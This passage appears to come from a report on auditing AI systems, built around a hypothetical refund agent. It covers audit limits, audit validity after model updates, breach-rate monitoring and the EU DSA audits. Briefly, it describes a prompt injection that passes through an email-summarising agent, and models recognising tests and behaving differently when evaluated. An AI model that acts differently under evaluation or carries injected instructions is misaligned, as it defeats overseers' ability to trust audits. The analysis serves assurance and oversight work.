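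For the refund agent, an opposing team might point out that the tests covered only ordinary requests. If a customer found a sentence that always got a $190 refund and posted it online, 5,000 people could use it to collect $950,000 in a month without triggering the payment limit. The retailer would then have to add a control, such as a cap on total daily refunds, or give up its $200,000 claim. But this method works only if someone thinks of the right objection, and a team that the retailer pays may not try very hard to find it.

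## The inherent limits of audit

An auditor can choose good criteria, draw a proper sample and still reach the wrong conclusion, and accountants accept this. ISA 200 states that a material error discovered later doesn't by itself show that the auditor did the work badly. However, these limits don't justify accepting weak evidence.

### Limits that apply to any audit

Some uncertainty comes from the thing being measured. Managers who prepare accounts, for example, have to estimate how many customers will never pay, and several estimates may be acceptable. More auditing doesn't narrow that range. The refund policy's phrase "in reasonable condition" creates the same problem. If the agent's breach rate is 0.13% under a strict reading and 0.07% under a lenient one, grading ten times as many decisions would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which reading is right.

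Most audit evidence is also persuasive rather than conclusive. The retailer's records may show that a supervisor approved a $450 refund at 10:14, which is good evidence that someone clicked a button but weaker evidence that a supervisor read the request. If the same supervisor approved 300 refunds in ten minutes, the auditor has a reason to doubt the approvals, but even when approvals are an hour apart, the auditor can't be certain that anyone read the requests.

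A client may withhold information, deliberately or by mistake. Suppose the agent switches to a backup model whenever its main provider has an outage, and a separate system stores the backup model's decisions. The data team might forget to hand them over. A dishonest retailer could also delete the records of wrongful refusals. This would be hard to notice because refusals, unlike approved refunds, leave no bank payments for the auditor to check. Deception is even harder to catch when several people cooperate to falsify records.

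Finally, users want the report while it is still useful and at a price someone will pay. At three minutes per decision, grading a month's 1,000,000 decisions would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 28 people. By then the retailer would probably have changed the agent. IFAC doesn't accept difficulty or expense as a reason to skip a check that has no alternative. Here the auditor could instead grade a sample of 20,000 decisions, which would take only 1,000 hours.

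### How often financial audits fall short

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In its 2025 inspections, its staff examined parts of 780 audits and found serious deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate fell from 20% to 8% for the Big Four accounting firms, but was 58% for foreign firms outside the global networks. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*).

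Internationally, however, regulators in 52 jurisdictions found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*.

In the PCAOB's main figures, a deficiency means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been right, so none of these figures is the share of audits that reached the wrong conclusion. Firm-by-firm results in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) imply that inspectors found deficiencies in about 39 of 312 audits by the six largest firms. Only one of the 312 led the company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). That figure probably understates how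 often the accounts were wrong, because the Center represents the audit profession and a company can correct an error only after someone finds it.

The inspected audits aren't a representative sample either. Inspectors choose most of them because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits could well be lower. But inspectors read only parts of each audit and may miss problems in the rest.

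The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after its parent agency replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right.

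Auditors appear to do worse at detecting fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips exposed 43% of 2,402 frauds. The victims' internal auditors were the next most common source, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. External auditors were the first to detect only 3% of cases in the 2024 edition. Their share was also 3% in a much older edition, in which 7% of frauds came to light by accident, according to The American Genius.

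Not all of the other 97% were frauds that external auditors ought to have found. About 90% of the cases in the 2026 edition involved theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $100,000, and only 6% involved false financial statements. A theft of $100,000 is rarely material to a large company, and auditors aren't responsible for finding immaterial errors. A typical fraud lasted 12 months, so a tip could easily expose it before the annual audit. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that people didn't commit because they feared an audit.

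To calculate a true error rate, researchers would have to know how many favourable opinions covered materially wrong accounts, including errors that nobody ever found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) came closest to counting the hidden cases. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny, and more of their old frauds surfaced. From this the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It defines fraud more widely than false accounts, so its estimate isn't an error rate for audits either.

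### Limits particular to AI

An auditor may treat one component of a company as enough to judge the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a retailer might submit its website agent, which has a payment limit, while an older agent with no limit handles refunds by phone. Even if the report on the website agent is accurate, a customer who phones would be wrong to rely on it.

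The gap can be larger for AI developers, because a model can do harm before the company releases it, for example if staff let it write code and manage servers. An audit of public products would miss that model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal uses, computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as its products.

Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the retailer adds an agent that reads customers' emails and sends summaries to the refund agent. The email agent can't pay anyone, and the refund agent ignores instructions in customers' messages, so both pass their tests. But the refund agent trusts the summaries, so an instruction hidden in a customer's email could reach it through a summary.

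Parts of a system that each behave as expected can still be dangerous in combination, a problem that predates AI agents. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its leg sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and its software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew about the false signals, and the software was meant to stop the engines on landing, so the danger came from the combination of the two. Testing every combination of agents becomes impractical as their number grows, since ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more.

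An auditor with restricted access may be able to see that something goes wrong but not why. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 4% of requests with gift receipts. Its search tool may be fetching an outdated policy, the model may be misreading the current one, or a filter may be removing the photograph of the receipt. An insurer needs to know the cause to judge whether the problem will return, and an engineer needs to know it to fix the problem.

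At a minimum, an auditor needs to be able to send requests to a model and observe its answers, according to Diakopoulos. Depending on the claim being audited, the auditor may also need the model's parameters, source code or training data. A retailer can give the auditor access to its own search tool and filters, but the parameters usually belong to the model's developer, so the auditor needs both companies to cooperate. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share private information usually do so under one-off contracts and can influence what outsiders examine and publish.

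A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers designed that software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

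*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. It may have recognised the test in other conversations without saying so. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

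An auditor can largely avoid this problem with the refund agent by grading past decisions from the logs, since the agent could not have known which ones an auditor would later choose. The problem is harder to avoid for situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, because someone has to stage them. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, should make tests harder to recognise, but it covers only situations like those that have already occurred.

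### What more money or access would remove

A bigger budget or better access would reduce most of these limits but not remove them.

| Limit | What more money or access would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Careless grading | Disagreement between reasonable readings of the policy |
| Persuasive evidence | Doubts that a second record can settle | The step from any record to what actually happened |
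| Withheld or false information | Honest omissions and clumsy deletions | Careful collusion, and events that nobody recorded |
| Time and cost | Small samples | Delay, during which the system may change |
| Examining the wrong part | Nearly all of it, if the auditor sees every system | Systems that the company hides |
| Unsafe combinations | Untested pairs | Most larger groups, and combinations with future systems |
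| Restricted access | The restriction itself | Behaviour that nobody can explain even with full access |
| Test recognition | Obviously artificial tests | Doubt about rare situations that testers have to stage |

Cost is a hard limit to remove even with more money, because extra work usually takes extra time, and the conclusion may be out of date when it arrives. The problem of examining the wrong part is much easier to fix. The retailer could give the auditor a complete list of its agents at almost no cost, and the auditor could check it against payments to model providers.

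Large models are opaque, so even an auditor with full access to a model's parameters might still not know why it refused a particular refund.

Some effects of AI appear over years, so no single audit can detect them. Diakopoulos, citing earlier research, says that some of AI's effects on society can't be audited. If customers gradually stop contesting refusals because the agent never reverses them, an audit of one month's decisions won't show the change, whatever its budget.

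The distinction matters when a company explains why an audit was narrow. If the retailer refuses to share its logs, the auditor shouldn't call the missing evidence an inherent limitation, because the retailer could choose to provide it.

### The expectation gap

Since the 1970s, accountants have used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what audits deliver and what the public believes they deliver. A favourable opinion on a company's accounts does not assure anyone that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. Yet when an audited company collapses, people question the auditors' work. The accountants' body ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries for *Closing the Expectation Gap in Audit* (2019). Only about a quarter could identify what an auditor does, and 70% thought audits should evolve to prevent company failures.

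*An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) suggests that the public is mostly not to blame for the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do. Porter surveyed auditors, users of accounts and the public in New Zealand. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 16% to auditors who failed to do what standards already required, and 50% to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that no law or standard imposed.

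All of these could arise with the refund agent. A customer who sees "independently audited" on the retailer's website might believe that the agent never makes mistakes. No audit can guarantee that, so the only remedy is a clearer explanation. The customer might also assume that the auditor checked how the agent handles personal data, which is a reasonable expectation, and the retailer could commission that check. If the customer assumes that the auditor graded the sample competently, but the auditor did not, someone needs to supervise the auditor.

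Accountants have tried similar remedies, including public education, longer reports and wider duties. American standard setters recently approved a new standard to enhance and clarify auditors' duties on fraud, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Longer reports help only people who read them, so customers of AI systems would probably benefit more from one plain sentence beside the word "audited", such as "The auditor did not examine data protection", than from several pages on the meaning of assurance.

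In *The Impossibility of Eliminating the Expectations Gap*, Sikka and colleagues (1998) doubt that any remedy can close the gap for good, because people keep contesting what an audit is for and its meaning never settles. That seems especially likely for AI audits, since the systems and the public's worries about them are both changing quickly.

### Power's criticism

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread through Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and Power argued that they often reassured people without informing them. Many auditors checked an organisation's internal controls and hardly looked at the work itself. Organisations changed what they did to make it easier to audit. When an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing and seldom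 asked whether auditing worked.

The same could easily happen with the refund agent. The retailer might stop giving goodwill refunds because graders can't agree on them, then add an approval box that supervisors tick without reading the request. A certifier could confirm that the box exists, and the insurer and the regulator would feel better informed even though customers were being treated worse than before.

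Defenders of audit reply that even an imperfect check deters misconduct and corrects mistakes. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a field experiment that tested deterrence on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Guaranteed audits reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points. However, officials in the audited villages gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, a practice that auditors were less likely to penalise.

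Evidence of correction is harder to interpret. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 86% of the audits they reviewed at the firm BDO in 2023 and in 34% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook. The firm may have learned from its inspections, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. Auditors also find errors that clients fix before publishing their accounts, and none of the failure figures include these corrections.

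The reply is a convincing defence of having audits, but it doesn't show that a particular audit is any good. Olken could measure the effect only because independent engineers dug up samples of the roads and estimated what they should have cost. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a separate count of wrongful refusals before and after audits began. Deterrence also works only on people who know they have something to hide. The retailer's managers may keep better logs if they expect an auditor, but they won't fix a flaw in the model that none of them has noticed.

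## How long an audit conclusion stays valid

An insurer might receive an audit report on the refund agent's March decisions in late April and consult it again in the autumn, when the retailer's cover comes up for renewal. The conclusion about March is still true, but the insurer wants to know how the agent will behave over the coming year, and the retailer or its model provider may have changed the agent several times since March.

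### Dates and periods

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives a conclusion about a company's controls on a single date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, commissioned one, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). The auditor concluded that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, and signed the opinion four and a half months later, on 16 December. The opinion covers only the design of the controls, which would do their job if they operated effectively on 1 August.

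A Type 2 report covers a period, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, on a compliance product, covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The auditor signed it on 26 May 2026 and concluded that the controls operated effectively throughout that period. According to Deloitte, Type 2 reports cover 6 to 12 months, and companies usually commission a Type 1 report only in their first year.

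The difference would matter for the refund agent's $200 payment limit. An auditor who examined the limit's design on 31 March could properly conclude that it was sound that day. An auditor who tested the limit over the whole month should also discover that an engineer had switched it off for a week.

Neither type covers the future. Both auditors warn that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, or that people may stop following the procedures. Their evidence consists of past events, and someone can change the system the day after the report is signed. A year of working controls is a good reason to expect them to keep working, but the reader has to make that inference. That inference is riskier for an AI agent because a supplier can change the agent without the retailer's knowledge.

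### What can change

The audited configuration is the exact model version, instructions, tools, filters and permissions that the auditor examined. A conclusion may no longer be valid if any of these change, or if the agent's surroundings change while the configuration stays the same.

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Who usually makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider swaps in a newer model, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | The model's developer or the cloud provider |
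| System instructions | Someone adds "keep replies short" | The retailer |
| Tools | The payment tool starts to accept partial refunds | The retailer or a software supplier |
| Filters | A stricter filter removes photographs of receipts | The retailer or the provider |
| Routing | Requests go to a smaller model at busy times | The provider |
| Retrieved data | A new returns policy replaces the old one in the search index | The retailer |
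| Users and their requests | Businesses start to buy from the shop | Nobody has to touch the system |

The retailer can record its own changes but may never hear about the provider's. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a customer normally adopts a new version deliberately.

### Evidence that deployed models change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach particular models) at ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even in an unchanged system, so the researchers compared each day's readings with the next day's and flagged only very large shifts.

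The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models whose parameters are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

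The method can detect a single step of extra training and can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have made no difference to anyone's results. It works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* provides better evidence of harm. It describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, then removed the instruction on 20 April after a test showed a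 3% drop in performance.

The interface that other companies pay to use for the same models was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first either. The company began to investigate because users complained, and it had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation in feedback.

### When a changed system is still the audited system

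When an audited system changes, it is more useful to ask whether the auditor's evidence still supports each conclusion than whether the system is still the same one. If any change made it a new system, most reports would expire within weeks, often because of changes that make no difference. But if it stayed the same system as long as it kept its name, a report on the refund agent could remain valid after every part the auditor examined had been replaced.

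If the provider puts **a new model behind the same interface**, the evidence about the old model's breach rate is of little use for estimating the new one's. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives a small example, in which a system picks a set of possible answers to each exam question and aims to leave out the right answer at most 10% of the time. When the researchers switched to a smaller model but kept the old model's settings, the system left out the right answer 16.4% of the time. New settings for the smaller model brought that down to 9.9%. The retailer's auditor should therefore withdraw the conclusion about the breach rate until someone has tested the new model. The conclusion about the payment limit can stand because the payment software hasn't changed.

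**A reworded instruction** looks much less serious, but the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's instruction was two sentences long and passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of tests revealed the drop. The retailer's auditor can check such an edit fairly cheaply by running the old requests through the new version and looking at what changed. *RADE* (2026) defines a measure for this, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

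D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

Suppose the auditor graded 20,000 decisions and found 7 breaches. The new version reaches a different outcome on 150 of the same requests, so D is about 0.75%, and people need to regrade only those 150. If they find 9 new breaches and 2 of the old ones are gone, the total is 14. A sample of 20,000 supports the retailer's limit only if it contains 12 or fewer breaches, so the conclusion no longer holds, even though 99.25% of the outcomes are the same.

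The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as an approved refund of $90 that should have been $19, so the auditor should compare the amounts too. *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. Otherwise the retailer could adjust its instructions until they worked on the 20,000 known requests and learn little about how they work on others.

**A new class of customer** can arrive while the configuration stays identical. If the shop opens to businesses, which return 500 items at a time and send invoices instead of receipts, the old sample contains nothing like their requests, so the auditor's conclusion about the breach rate doesn't carry over. With the new model, by contrast, the system changed but one of the old conclusions still held.

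### Conditions, triggers and monitoring

The simplest remedy is to write **validity conditions** into the report. The auditor of the refund agent could state that the conclusion applies only to a named model version, a dated set of instructions, a specific list of tools and sales to consumers. Brundage and colleagues would go further and automatically downgrade a certificate, pending review, when one of its conditions fails. This takes little effort, but it depends on someone noticing the failure. The retailer would need a contract that requires its provider to announce changes, and many providers may refuse.

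The auditor can also agree in advance on **events that trigger a fresh review**, such as a new model, a serious incident or a new product line. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the deployer's own tests. A gate works only if the retailer can stay on the old version in the meantime. If the provider changes the model without notice, the retailer can find out only afterwards, perhaps by tracking probabilities as Chauvin and colleagues did. They estimate that hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, and suggest using an alert to trigger a more thorough investigation.

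It is difficult to choose which events should trigger recertification, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should be required. An auditor who had to recertify after every edit would never finish. But recertifying only for new models would have missed the first two of Anthropic's three problems, and the auditor would have had a reason to look at the third only because the company released a new model on the same day.

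**Continuous monitoring** measures behaviour directly, so it can catch changes that nobody announced. It is the most expensive of these options if people have to grade the decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. They would check governance and safety culture once or twice a year, each release or incident after it happens, and the live system's behaviour continuously.

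### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. But developers want to keep improving AI devices. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have future changes approved along with the original device.

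The plan contains a list of specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one with pass marks set in advance, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can test. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. If an update misses its pass mark or falls outside the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation.

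Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on test data from patients whose records were not used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an approved predetermined change control plan (PCCP). One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative devices. A plan also doesn't help much when a device gets worse without any update. According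 to *AEGIS*, gradual decline doesn't count as a reportable event, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

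An auditor could use this approach for the refund agent. The retailer might list the changes it expects to make, such as new wording in the instructions or an updated returns policy, and the test that each must pass. The auditor would later check whether the retailer had followed its plan. This would work well for the retailer's own changes but badly for the provider's, because the retailer rents its model, while a device manufacturer usually controls its own.

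### Detecting a rise in the breach rate

Suppose an unannounced update raises the agent's breach rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, or from 1,000 breaches a month to 5,000. If people grade a random sample of 1,350 decisions and raise an alarm at four or more breaches, they will detect the rise about 90% of the time. If the rate is still 0.1%, they will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

That false-alarm rate is acceptable for a single check, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. Over a year, it is about 45% with a new sample every month and about 92% with a new sample every week. After a few false alarms, the retailer's staff would probably start to ignore them. To keep the yearly chance below 5% with weekly checks, the staff would have to grade about 2,850 decisions a week and wait for ten breaches before raising an alarm.

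A sequential test lets people check the results after every decision without this penalty. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and compares the two possible rates. Each breach multiplies the score by 0.005 ÷ 0.001, which is 5. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.995 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.996. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Two breaches in the first 57 decisions would trigger the alarm. If the second breach came later, the correct decisions before it would have lowered the score too much for it to reach 20.

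The threshold is 20, which is 1 divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm, here 5%. While the breach rate is 0.1% or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the inequality for the same purpose. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies the same multiplication to a range of possible new rates, so nobody has to guess 0.5% in advance.

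If the breach rate rises when monitoring begins, the test needs about 900 graded decisions on average to detect the increase. At 100 graded decisions a day, this takes nine days, during which the agent makes about 300,000 decisions and commits about 1,500 breaches.

With the simple version, the score will typically have fallen below a billionth after 10,000 graded decisions at the old rate, and the monitor would then need about 6,800 more decisions to detect the rise. One solution is to start an additional score each month and raise the threshold to 240 (12 × 20), which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. Detection then takes about 1,500 decisions on average if the rate rises at the start of a month, and longer if it rises later in the month.

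All these figures assume correct grading. The AI grader described earlier wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions, so its flagged rate would rise only from about 1.1% to 1.4%. A person would have to confirm each flag before it counted as a breach.

### The auditor as part of the control system

If the auditor runs this monitor, the retailer may come to rely on it. Suppose the auditor's alarm catches a bad update in May, and the retailer then stops doing its own weekly review. The alarm has become one of the retailer's controls. At the end of the year, the auditor would have to judge its own alarm along with the retailer's other controls, and would have an obvious reason to be lenient.

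The usual answer is to divide the work as in SOC 2 reports. In both reports described above, the company is responsible for designing and operating the controls, and the auditor only gives an opinion on them. The retailer would run the monitor, investigate the alarms and decide whether to reverse an update. The auditor would regrade some of the decisions, plant known breaches to see whether the monitor catches them, and look for alarms that staff ignored. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from work such as consulting.

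This division is harder to maintain if the auditor also collects live data, as Brundage and colleagues expect in a mature system. An auditor who sees the breach rate reach 0.5% can hardly wait until the annual report to say so. The auditor could tell the retailer and suspend the conclusion, but leave the repair to the retailer. When the auditor later assesses the retailer's controls, it would help to ask what those controls would have caught without the auditor's warning. Here they would have caught nothing after May, because the retailer had stopped its own review.

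## What legally required audits of algorithms have delivered

Two laws already make companies hire independent auditors to examine algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some of the software that employers use in hiring.

### How the Digital Services Act audits work

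The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. These services' duties range from concrete ones, such as acknowledging reports of illegal content, to open-ended ones, such as identifying and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Several duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each person sees. Outsiders have often questioned the figures that platforms publish about themselves, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes sustained calls for a way to verify them.

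For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform uses, and "negative" if it didn't comply. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will respond. The platform can reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures.

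### The results so far

The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors had checked 19 services against 178 obligations. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative overall opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 16 of 19 (84%), probably because it separates out cases where the auditor declined to give an overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms.

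The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a service complies, because a single failure makes it negative. In the second round, a year later, only 6% of conclusions on individual obligations were negative, yet 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who reported illegal content what was decided and how to contest it. Only 5% received a negative conclusion on properly identifying systemic risks, and none did on recommender systems. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but it is also much easier to show that a notice was late than that a risk assessment missed something.

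The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG presents as a steady improvement. That may be right, but these percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor fails a platform on a duty and the next declines to judge it, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

A third round of reports has now appeared. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call such documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication built an AI search tool to help people read them.

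### What evidence the auditors gathered

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors tested algorithms in the first round of audits. It compared the evidence for three sets of rules in four reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

| Rule | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system during the period |
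| No adverts based on profiling for users the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state as "reasonable certainty" | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| No adverts targeted by profiling on sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested that the system blocked adverts containing forbidden keywords |

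Most of this evidence concerns settings, definitions and contracts. EY did test behaviour by comparing YouTube's recommendations, but the report doesn't measure how much the settings changed them. The advertising checks could miss indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" may be able to reach many of them by selecting an interest in glucose meters and sugar-free recipes.

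Solarova and colleagues also found that KPMG, which admitted the limits of its evidence, reached less favourable conclusions than EY, which made confident claims with little support. This would be worrying if it were a general pattern, but four reports by two firms are too few to establish one. The researchers could read only the public versions, so the auditors may have done more than the reports describe. Thin evidence in an audit also doesn't show that the platform broke the law.

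They recommend adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts posing as teenagers and young adults with the same interests would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the teenagers didn't see significantly fewer personalised adverts than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

That inference is unsafe, because a test with too few accounts might miss a real difference and make a compliant platform look non-compliant. A better test would compare teenage accounts with different interests. If gaming fans see more gaming adverts than fitness fans while both watch the same videos, the platform is probably using their histories. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current tests of this kind are often artificial and hard to replicate.

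### How large the samples were

Sekwenz and colleagues compared the sampling methods in the first-round reports. EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If it found an exception, it checked at least 15 more. KPMG drew larger random samples for riskier controls but gave less detail, and Deloitte mentioned mathematical models without saying which ones. In one test for the fashion retailer Zalando, Deloitte looked at 16 notices.

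If all 25 items are correct, the binomial calculation used for the refund agent shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%, with 95% confidence. One exception in 40 items supports about the same limit. Snapchat's report sets a materiality threshold of 5% errors, and it would take 59 items without an error to show by sampling alone that the rate is below that.

Auditors combine these samples with other evidence about controls, which partly justifies testing so few cases. If software sends the same confirmation to everyone who reports a post, one test may be almost as informative as 25. But moderation decisions vary by post and language, so auditors can learn very little from 25 of them about a platform with tens of millions of users.

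### Who decides what the law means

The DSA uses words such as "promptly" and "frequently" without defining them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For complaint handling, for example, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

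The European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Under the preamble to its rules, an auditor who doubts a benchmark that the platform has met should give a "positive with comments" opinion, not a "negative" one. Holznagel argues that this isn't enough, because the Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. That seems right, since otherwise a platform could pass by choosing an easy definition.

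Auditors in the first round still had a difficult job, because they had no earlier reports to follow and no settled criteria for judging whether a platform had dealt properly with, say, a risk to public debate. The Commission did not issue guidelines on protecting minors until July 2025. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) reports that, before the rules were final, Booking.com objected that other sectors usually reserve reasonable assurance for "highly quantitative" subjects. Google had warned that different auditors would apply the standard inconsistently.

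Auditors also limited what their conclusions covered. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on how YouTube's algorithms are designed, operated or monitored, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. This exclusion is reasonable for a duty to publish information, since an auditor can confirm that a description is accurate without vouching for the system. It is much harder to justify for the duty to reduce risks that the algorithm itself may cause. The rules allow this exclusion, however, because they require tests of algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary.

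### Duties that auditors declined to judge

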